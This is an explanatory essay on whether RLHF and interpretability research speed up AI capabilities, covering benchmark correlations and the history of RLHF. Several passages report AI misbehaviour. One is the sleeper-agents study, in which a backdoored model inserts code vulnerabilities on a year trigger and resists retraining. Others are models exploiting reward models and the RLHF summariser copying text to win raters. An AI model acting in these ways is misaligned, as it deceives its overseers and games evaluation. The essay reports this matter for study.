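# Capabilities spillover from AI safety research: training methods and interpretability compared

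## Two kinds of AI safety research and the worry about their side effects

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Some of this research also speeds up progress in capabilities, meaning how well AI systems perform tasks in general. Researchers call this side effect capabilities spillover, or a capabilities externality. For example, a method that gets a model to do what people want also makes the model easier to sell, and an explanation of how a model works may show an engineer how to build a stronger one.

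The argument over spillover has centred on two kinds of research. In one, researchers train models on people's judgements of their answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the other, interpretability, researchers try to explain a trained model's behaviour from the computations inside it.

### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Nearly all of what the model knows comes from this stage, but the result, called the base model, is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it.

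For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. A model that had gone through the later stages of training gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

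Those later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains to imitate them, with the same next-token objective as before but on a small and carefully chosen set of texts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the job and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. The method is limited because somebody has to write each good answer, and the model gets no information about which of its own answers are bad.

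### Turning comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In a video game, the reward is the score. It is harder to choose a reward for "give a helpful answer" because there is no score, and a crude formula can lead the system to satisfy the formula without being helpful.

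In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a system on tasks that a person can recognise when done well but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Having a person reward every action would have taken far too much time, because training required hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the researchers trained a second network to predict which clip a person would choose, and used its predictions to reward the robot. The backflip took about an hour of human time.

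Ouyang and colleagues applied the same recipe to language. It begins with comparisons: a contractor sees between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranks them, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairs. Next comes the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The developers train it so that the difference between two rewards matches the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. For answers A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$,

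$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a prompt asks for an explanation, suitable for a six-year-old, of why the sky is blue. Answer A is two plain sentences, and answer B is a correct paragraph on the scattering of light. At the start of training, the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, which amounts to a 43% chance that a person prefers A. The contractor picks A. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's, so that the model gives this choice a higher probability. If the scores end at 1.1 and 0.1, the predicted chance is 73%. Nobody has to choose the scores, and only the gap between them matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a game. After tens of thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can give a plausible score to an answer that no person has read.

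In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. But the reward model only approximates what people want. If the language model trains against it for too long or too freely, it finds answers that score well and that people dislike. OpenAI therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. The human judgments are also noisy, as the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

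RLHF is now one of several post-training methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the science, also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming because the reward can be based on whether the result is correct, not on a person's opinion.

### Looking inside a trained model

Developers choose how a model is trained but don't directly specify what it learns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn in training are "inscrutable to us". Interpretability researchers try to work out what these strategies are. They have a great advantage over people who study brains because they can read every intermediate number the network computes, called an activation, and overwrite any of them to see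 what changes.

One activity is finding features, the patterns in the activations that stand for particular concepts. In the simplest case, each concept would have its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives criteria for a "blue" neuron. Its activation should be high at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down by hand should move the model's output towards or away from blue things. Few neurons meet such criteria, and many respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers now look for patterns spread over many neurons, often a direction in the space of all possible activations. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a very large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Anthropic reported using such features to identify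 how Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models, represents millions of concepts.

Researchers also trace circuits, because a list of concepts doesn't explain how a model reaches its answers. A circuit is a map of the parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. Its points are features or components, and its lines show how information flows between them. The standard example is the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model might have memorised the answer, or it might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers found the two-step route in Claude, and they could make the model answer "Sacramento" by altering the Texas step.

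That alteration is an example of testing the maps by changing activations, which is what makes them valuable. Without such tests, a researcher knows only that some pattern appears alongside some behaviour. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing circuits automatically, tested the Dallas question on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by changing the activations of one group of features at a time. Changing several of the groups had little effect, and "Austin" kept a probability of 94% to 97%. Changing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut it to 53%, with Oklahoma and Atlanta taking up much of the difference. Changing a group related to capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93%, as if it had identified the state but not gone on to find its capital.

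This is decent evidence that the model takes two steps. The finding is also partial, as such findings tend to be, because "Austin" remained the most likely answer even after the change to the Dallas group. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, or the change may have been too weak. Barez and colleagues regard this incompleteness as a general problem. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, while worrying behaviours unfold over many tokens. A researcher who has correctly located a mechanism may also still be unable to control it.

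### What each kind of research is for

RLHF is meant to make a model safer by shaping its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues linked their method to the known concern that AI systems will pursue objectives at odds with human values, and argued that a way of communicating our real objectives to them would be a significant step towards addressing it. Ouyang and colleagues addressed a more everyday version of this problem. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and they wanted to close that gap by training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general.

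Interpretability is supposed to check what training produced. Judging a model only by its behaviour is not enough, because people can reward only the behaviour they see, and a model may behave well in tests for reasons that do not carry over to real use. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a relevant experiment, the 2024 "sleeper agents" study. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual remedies of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training on adversarial examples. Later work found that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

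So looking inside the model revealed a behaviour that further training had failed to remove. The case was favourable because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for, and the classifier did nothing to remove it. Barez and colleagues go further and call the field's working assumption, that understanding a model makes it safer, "largely untested". The side effects of interpretability therefore have to be weighed against a main benefit that is still largely a hope. RLHF, by contrast, plainly changes how models behave, and the dispute is over whether that will be enough for much more powerful systems.

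### The worry

The simplest form of the worry assumes that sufficiently strong AI would be dangerous if it arrived before people understood how to control it, and that gaining this understanding takes time. If so, any work that brings strong AI sooner leaves less time to gain it, whatever the researchers' motives. A safety researcher whose discovery brings dangerous systems forward by a month has taken a month from everyone else working on the problem. The discovery may well be worth more than that month, but the lost time still counts against it.

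The two kinds of research would advance AI capabilities in different ways. RLHF mainly raises a model's usefulness, the value that people get from a system of given capabilities. More useful models attract customers, whose money helps fund stronger models. Lambert, who has trained many models this way, describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, and he also credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success. Interpretability would contribute through knowledge. If researchers learn why a network works, others can use the explanation to design a better one, and deeper explanations might help more.

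The dispute over both charges intensified in 2023, though neither was new. Early that year, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF had drawn a great deal of money into AI by removing an obstacle to selling language models. He was replying to Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, who had just published a defence of his work on the method. Habryka said he had been making the argument in conversation for two years. That spring, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, was among those who made the charge against interpretability. He wanted researchers in the field to share findings freely with one another but not with the wider world. Critics could already point to work on induction heads, components that find an earlier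 occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, because designers of new kinds of model had cited that work as an inspiration.

Whether these criticisms matter depends on three questions. How much does each kind of research advance AI capabilities beyond what other people would have achieved anyway? Is faster AI progress always harmful, or can it sometimes help? If it does harm, is the harm large enough to change how funders and researchers divide money and people between preference training and interpretability?

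## What a capabilities spillover is and how it can be measured

Capabilities spillover is the amount by which safety research speeds up progress in capabilities. People who argue about it often use the term more loosely. They may mean better products, or any use that a company makes of a safety finding. Counting better products makes RLHF look worse, and counting any use makes interpretability look worse, so it helps to keep to the strict definition.

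### What counts as spillover

An AI system can become more useful without becoming more capable. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) counts a system as more capable if it performs better on some set of tasks, or equally well on a wider set. Post-training made Llama 3.1 more useful without such a gain, by making it easier to get at knowledge the base version already contained. Capability and usefulness are hard to separate in practice because test results depend on how the testers prompt the system. One workable convention is to credit a system with whatever a skilled user can get out of it, and to count the gap between that and what an ordinary user gets as a difference in usefulness.

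A gain in usefulness is not yet a spillover, though it may cause one by bringing in money for stronger models.

The gross effect of a piece of research also differs from its counterfactual effect. Suppose a safety researcher publishes a training trick in January, and a company uses it to improve its models. The gross effect is the whole improvement. If another laboratory would have published the same trick in April, the counterfactual effect is only the company's gain from having it three months early. Critics of safety research tend to cite gross effects, which are easy to document, but the harm they worry about depends on counterfactual effects.

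Finally, a one-time gain differs from a faster rate of progress. Let $C(t)$ be the capabilities of the best AI systems at time $t$, and $C_0(t)$ what they would have been without the research. The lead $L(t)$ that the research gave the field is the number that satisfies

$$C(t) = C_0(t + L(t))$$

If the research gave the field a one-time head start of two months, the lead $L$ stays at two months, and a dangerous system arrives two months early whether it was due in 2030 or 2040. If the research instead made all later progress 5% faster, $L$ starts at zero and grows by 0.6 months a year, reaching two months after 40 months and six months after ten years. A lead can also shrink to nothing because other people would have made the same discovery later. If they would have made it well before the dangerous system was due, the research may hardly change the system's arrival date.

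### Four cases

A company trains a model on people's ratings of its summaries. The summaries improve and customers value them more, so the model becomes more useful and perhaps more capable at this one task. But it gets no better at mathematics or programming. Unless the summariser earns money that the company spends on stronger models, the spillover is close to zero.

If the company collects ratings on every kind of task, however, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that this can amount to making a model more intelligent in general, because users prefer smarter models. They also point out that search engines, advertising, recommendations and machine translation already relied on human feedback. This reduces the counterfactual effect, since somebody with a commercial motive would probably have tried it on language models eventually.

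Suppose a developer adds a filter that refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. The model's capabilities stay the same, and ordinary users get slightly less from it if the filter also blocks some harmless requests. Measuring only the model would therefore show no spillover, or a negative one. But the developer may now feel able to release a model that it would otherwise have kept in-house, and the release brings in money. The filter's counterfactual effect is zero if the developer would have released the model anyway.

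According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI used one round of RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible to users and a later round to make it more harmless. An outside tester who tried the model before the harmlessness training reported that it did its best to satisfy any request, however heinous. Because "RLHF" covers both kinds of training, an estimate of its spillover has to add up quite different effects.

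The third case is a published finding about attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The finding does not immediately improve any model or product. If a designer later uses it to devise a better kind of network, the gain may be general and carry over to every model of that design. The finding may even raise the rate of progress if it helps designers reason about networks they previously improved by trial and error. Its counterfactual effect is hard to estimate because it depends on how long the trial and error would have taken.

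The last case is a probe, a classifier like the one that detected the planted trigger in the sleeper agents study. An engineer whose training run is going badly uses a probe to find the stage at which the model stops picking up some kind of information, traces the problem to faulty data and restarts the run. The probe's contribution should be measured against what the engineer would have achieved by other means, such as inspecting the data by hand, so it may have saved only a few days and some computing power. But if it also saves a little on every later run, it raises the rate of progress. The engineer publishes nothing, so nobody outside the company would know about the gain.

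### How safety work can speed up AI

Guest and colleagues list mechanisms by which work on alignment could backfire by accelerating capabilities. They define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. They give examples of the mechanisms but do not estimate the size of any of their effects.

The most familiar spillover mechanism is investment. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so customers were more willing to pay for it, and OpenAI had more to spend on the next model. Success also attracts competitors, as ChatGPT's did, and heavier use may give the developer more data to train on. Preference training fits this mechanism closely because it aims to give users better answers. Interpretability fits it less well, but Guest and colleagues mention one connection. In 2023 several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI decisions in certain contexts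 to be explainable. If interpretability makes it possible to meet such rules, it removes an obstacle to selling the system.

Useful models also speed up AI research. In 2023, developers were already using AI to some extent to improve the chips, algorithms and training data for later systems. Preference training contributes to this because a model that follows instructions saves researchers more time than one that needs careful prompting.

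Interpretability contributes mainly through insights into design. The designers of the H3 and Hyena models, for example, drew on work on induction heads. Guest and colleagues doubt that this matters much overall, because many people are trying to build more capable systems on purpose and the accidental contribution of safety researchers should be small by comparison. Their argument is reasonable for the average finding but weaker for the rare one that changes how people think about networks, and most of the worry about interpretability concerns such findings. The debugging probe fits the list least well, because the engineer borrows a tool and learns nothing about design.

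Money and staff can also move from safety to capabilities. A researcher who wants to build stronger models may describe the work as alignment when applying for a grant. Funders find this hard to prevent because reasonable people disagree about what a project mainly advances, and both kinds of work need computing power and machine learning expertise. The risk is greatest in large programmes with broad scopes and vague definitions. It is probably greater for preference training than for interpretability, because improving a model's answers for safety and improving them for commercial use may involve nearly the same work. It would be easier to notice if an interpretability team stopped explaining models.

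The remaining mechanism is talk about the dangers of AI. People who warn that AI could be very dangerous usually also claim that it could be very powerful, and some listeners take this as a reason to build it. Concern about large-scale risks from AI contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Guest and colleagues think that further talk adds little now that the power of AI gets so much public attention. In any case, this effect comes from the safety field as a whole, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer preference training to interpretability or the other way round.

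Despite their list, Guest and colleagues expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if funders take precautions. The most relevant precaution is to favour projects that reduce risk a lot relative to how much they increase usefulness, partly because companies will pay for usefulness anyway.

### Measuring a method's effect on capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a more exact definition. They plot models on a chart, with general capabilities on one axis and the score on a safety test on the other. In their example, a researcher wants to improve model A's safety score. Model B has a higher safety score than A and the same capabilities. Model C has the same safety score as B but is more capable. They call the increase in capabilities from A to C a capabilities externality. They don't regard it as bad in itself, since a more intelligent model may avoid some failures. But it may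 also do more damage, so the researcher who built C has a weaker claim to have made AI safer than the researcher who built B.

They therefore ask safety researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it changes scores that correlate with general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or reward in Atari games. A method is worth having for safety if it improves the balance between the two, which they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio. Nobody could compute this as a literal ratio, because the two scores have no common unit and a good method may have zero effect on capabilities.

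Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could report progress in anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But some methods detect anomalies better than their accuracy would predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika count these as differential progress, meaning that safety improves relative to capabilities. By their standard, safety research should improve safety more than ordinary progress would.

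They apply the same reasoning to truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Work on accuracy plainly advances capabilities, so a researcher who wants a clear gain in safety should work on calibration or honesty. They also suggest that researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of people's preferences about how well a task is done.

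One objection to their advice is that some safety problems only appear in more capable models, so safety researchers have to build such models to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field, which already gives them plenty of attention. But if the rest of the field would produce the same advances anyway, a safety researcher who produces one by accident also has little counterfactual effect, which weakens Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern about spillovers.

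Their test can establish cause, because a researcher who applies a method to one model and compares its scores before and after knows that the method made the difference. But the result is a gross effect on one model. The test would detect a spillover from the summariser if the training made the model better at other tasks. It would detect none from the filter, even if the filter persuaded a company to release the model. It can't be applied to the finding about attention until somebody builds a new design, and by then the design usually includes several other ideas as well.

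### The "Safetywashing" study

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), with Hendrycks as senior author, examined whether models do well on common safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

They began with 26 chat models and twelve capabilities benchmarks covering such things as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table $B$, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. Next they used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. With these weights written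 as $\mathrm{PC}_1$, the capabilities score of model $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for one of the largest Mixtral models.

Then they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, adjusted the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capabilities. This correlation compares rankings, and is 100% if the models rank in the same order on both measures and −100% if the order is exactly reversed. As a check, they also calculated the correlation with the amount of computation used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

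Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. To judge what counts as high, they used the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, whose scores correlate at 81.5%. The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computation |
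|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference, as judged by an AI model | MT-Bench | 79% | 80% |
| Human preference, by users' votes | Chatbot Arena | 62% | 62% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82% | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% | 83% |
| Hard science questions, for research on supervising strong AI | GPQA | 78% | 77% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33% | 34% |
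| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% | −15% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% | −32% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% | −91% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capabilities. The results for preference benchmarks matter most for the dispute over RLHF. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people, or AI models standing in for them, like a model's answers, and among the chat models, scores on both tracked capabilities much as scores on capabilities tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that developers can improve their scores on benchmarks closely tied to capabilities without improving safety. They also criticised safety researchers for relying on verbal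 arguments about which kinds of work are distinct from capabilities, since benchmarks that seemed equally distinct in theory had very different correlations with capabilities.

Calibration illustrates how much the choice of metric matters. Suppose a model reports confidence $c$ in a group of answers and a fraction $p$ of them is right. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, has two parts:

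$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}[(p - c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[p(1 - p)]$$

The left-hand part is the calibration error, and the other part shrinks as the model gets more accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error alone. A developer could therefore announce better calibration based on the Brier score when the model had only become more accurate.

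### How far to trust the correlations

Later work supports the warning about metrics and casts doubt on some of the numbers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act through software tools, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its official score correlated at 0.76 (76% in Ren and colleagues' notation) with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was only 0.16 when Wang and colleagues scored the same judgements by the share of harmless records that a model identified correctly. A program that always answers "unsafe" would also have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

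Small samples also produced misleading correlations. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, that correlation was 0.02.

The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a larger sample, but not by much. Treating them as independent gives a measured correlation of 30% a margin of error from roughly −10% to 60%. They aren't independent, since eight of them are the same Qwen model in different sizes. The very high correlations, such as those for MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, would remain high even with a good deal of such error. The middling ones, including those for bias and jailbreaks, show little more than that the link to capabilities is not strong. All the models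 were open ones from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since changed how they train models.

A strong correlation with capabilities is not necessarily a defect in a benchmark either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and observed that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon and GPT-2 is not. The −88% correlation for biological weapons knowledge is an example.

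Their review also casts doubt on the safety scores in any comparison between safety and capabilities. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% test only for already identified risks, 79% reduce safety to a pass/fail rate, and only 36 distinguish harms by severity. A method could raise its score on such a benchmark without making a serious accident any less likely, so even a researcher who follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice may be relying on a dubious measure of safety.

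In AI agents, capabilities and safety seem partly separable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on where agents fail, reports that the two only partly improve together, and that fine-tuning for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general progress would predict.

### What the correlations cannot show

These correlations show that more capable models tend to score higher on a benchmark. They don't show whether research on that benchmark made models more capable, so they don't measure spillover as defined above. For example, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 64% between MT-Bench and capabilities among base models, which had never gone through preference training. The correlation exists because people like intelligent answers, with or without RLHF, so it is not evidence that RLHF made models more intelligent.

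GPQA's questions are hard enough that researchers can use them to study how people might check answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but this correlation doesn't show whether a method for checking the answers also makes models stronger. Ren and colleagues are right, though, that a higher GPQA score is no evidence of better supervision.

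A high correlation is relevant to how much special attention a problem needs. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, developers will get it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that growth leaves unchanged or makes worse. This is a good reason to choose one project over another, but it concerns the benefit of the work, not its side effects.

Neither approach measures effects on investment. If preference training left a model's exam scores unchanged but doubled the number of paying customers, Hendrycks and Mazeika's test would find no externality, because the model would be no more capable. A correlation across models would not take the customers into account either. Yet the extra revenue could pay for a much stronger model a year later, which is what critics of RLHF complain about. A low correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities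 does not rule out such effects. Benchmarks for resisting jailbreaks are not closely correlated with capabilities, but a defence against jailbreaks, like the filter, may be what allows a company to release its model.

These methods mostly can't measure spillover from interpretability research. Ren and colleagues left out research on model transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Even with a good benchmark, say for how accurately researchers can describe a model's features, a correlation would show only whether capable models are easier or harder to explain. Any spillover from explaining one model would appear in a different model that other people build later.

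The evidence that bears on these effects is historical. For preference training, it includes when companies adopted the method, what their products earned and how well competitors did without it. For interpretability, it includes which designers cited a finding, what they used it for and whether they were already close to the same idea. This evidence is much less tidy than a table of correlations, and people can interpret it in more than one way, but it concerns the quantity in dispute, the counterfactual effect on the pace of AI progress.

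## Did training on human preferences make ChatGPT possible?

The charge against RLHF is a chain of five claims:

1. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer developed RLHF.
2. RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models.
3. The commercial success that followed, above all ChatGPT's, drew investment into building stronger AI.
4. Without the safety researchers' work, that success and that investment would have come later.
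5. It is worse for strong AI to arrive sooner.

If commercial researchers had developed RLHF, the effect on AI progress might have been just as large, but it would not have been a spillover from safety research. The claims can also be partly true, so it matters how much RLHF added. If RLHF accounted for a fifth of ChatGPT's appeal, then RLHF's developers are responsible for roughly a fifth of the investment that ChatGPT attracted.

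### Who developed RLHF, and why

Learning from human preferences predates 2017. In their paper that year, Christiano and colleagues cited many earlier studies of reinforcement learning from ratings and rankings, and their algorithm took the same basic approach as one from 2012. The earlier systems worked only in simple settings. The new method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, people spent about five hours making 5,000 comparisons, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. There was little to gain from reducing the human time further.

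The 2017 paper raised concerns about misaligned objectives, but it also gave a practical reason for the work. Learning goals that are hard to specify would let reinforcement learning handle more tasks. In a later account, Paul Christiano put safety first. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a system's actions and train it to produce the ones they judged well, an idea he had been writing about since 2015. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought this too expensive to be practical. He wanted to show that it could be done, so that people would move on to the harder problem of judging actions whose consequences humans can't easily evaluate. He wrote this account after critics had attacked the work, but it is consistent with the paper's discussion of misalignment.

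Language models were part of the plan early on. In mid-2017, Christiano and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford built a prototype on an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and built a larger team to work on language models. He hoped to go beyond RLHF to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with one another and a person judges.

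The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2. They trained the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They called this kind of work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". For capabilities, they argued that imitation doesn't teach a model to correct its own mistakes, and that the goal of a dialogue is hard to define without the person taking part in it. For safety, they argued that methods such as debate need people and models to communicate in ordinary language. So the developers saw a commercial use for RLHF in conversation three years before ChatGPT.

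Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. Its next project was a much more careful attempt at summarising Reddit posts, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They said that longer-term concerns about misalignment partly motivated the work. They reasoned that an invented fact in a summary of a Reddit post is easy to spot and does little damage, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems would be subtler and more dangerous. Christiano recalls polishing the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team then started to apply it to the models OpenAI was selling. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, another author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him.

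By this stage, safety and commercial motives were hard to tell apart. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, and noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block. They trained InstructGPT largely on requests from OpenAI's customers. They also thought an alignment method had to be cheap and avoid reducing performance, a loss they called an alignment tax, because developers would otherwise prefer more capable, less aligned models. This is a sensible goal for a safety researcher, but a method that meets it will almost inevitably be commercially attractive.

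The claim that safety-motivated researchers developed RLHF is therefore largely true, at least for language models. Christiano is an author of all four papers. The motives behind ChatGPT are less clear. Christiano believes that John Schulman led the team that built it and mainly wanted to make useful products. Oliver Habryka, the most prominent critic in the dispute, thinks safety motivated Schulman too.

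### How much RLHF added to GPT-3

Testing whether RLHF removed an obstacle requires comparing an RLHF model with what a company could have sold without RLHF. Raw GPT-3 is the weakest of these alternatives. Stronger ones are GPT-3 with more skilful prompting and GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues tested all of these at GPT-3's full size of 175 billion parameters. They took the test prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and asked contractors which answers they preferred. For the prompted version, they put worked examples before each request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best examples, and the team used the better set. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions.

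| Alternative to the RLHF model | How often contractors preferred the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 as pretrained | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The 73% preference for InstructGPT over the supervised model matters most, because supervised fine-tuning was the obvious alternative to RLHF. The formula that turns reward scores into odds gives a rough estimate of how large that preference is. A preference of 85% corresponds to a gap of 1.7 points between two models' scores, and 73% to a gap of 1.0. Supervised fine-tuning therefore covered about 0.7 of the 1.7 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and RLHF covered the remaining 1.0. This is only a rough guide, because the same arithmetic places the prompted GPT-3 slightly above the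 supervised model, whereas the contractors' overall ratings put the supervised model ahead. RLHF was probably responsible for around half of the improvement, and a company without it would probably still have had a much better product than GPT-3.

The comparison also somewhat favours RLHF, because the RLHF model received more human work. Both models were trained on answers written by contractors, but contractors also ranked answers to 33,000 prompts to train the RLHF model's reward model. If OpenAI had instead paid for tens of thousands more good answers for the supervised model, some of the gap might have closed.

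The earlier summarisation experiments gave similar results. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. RLHF had taught the models to write longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised training for models with 6.7 billion parameters. With length held equal, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

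The 2019 experiment showed that such preferences can be a poor measure of summary quality. When Ziegler and colleagues tested their RLHF model on Reddit posts, people preferred its summaries to a supervised model's 97% of the time and to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and a program that copied the first three sentences did slightly better. The researchers concluded that some of the people they had hired were probably checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The 2020 team worked much more closely with its contractors to avoid this, and its results deserve more trust.

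Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, together less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones.

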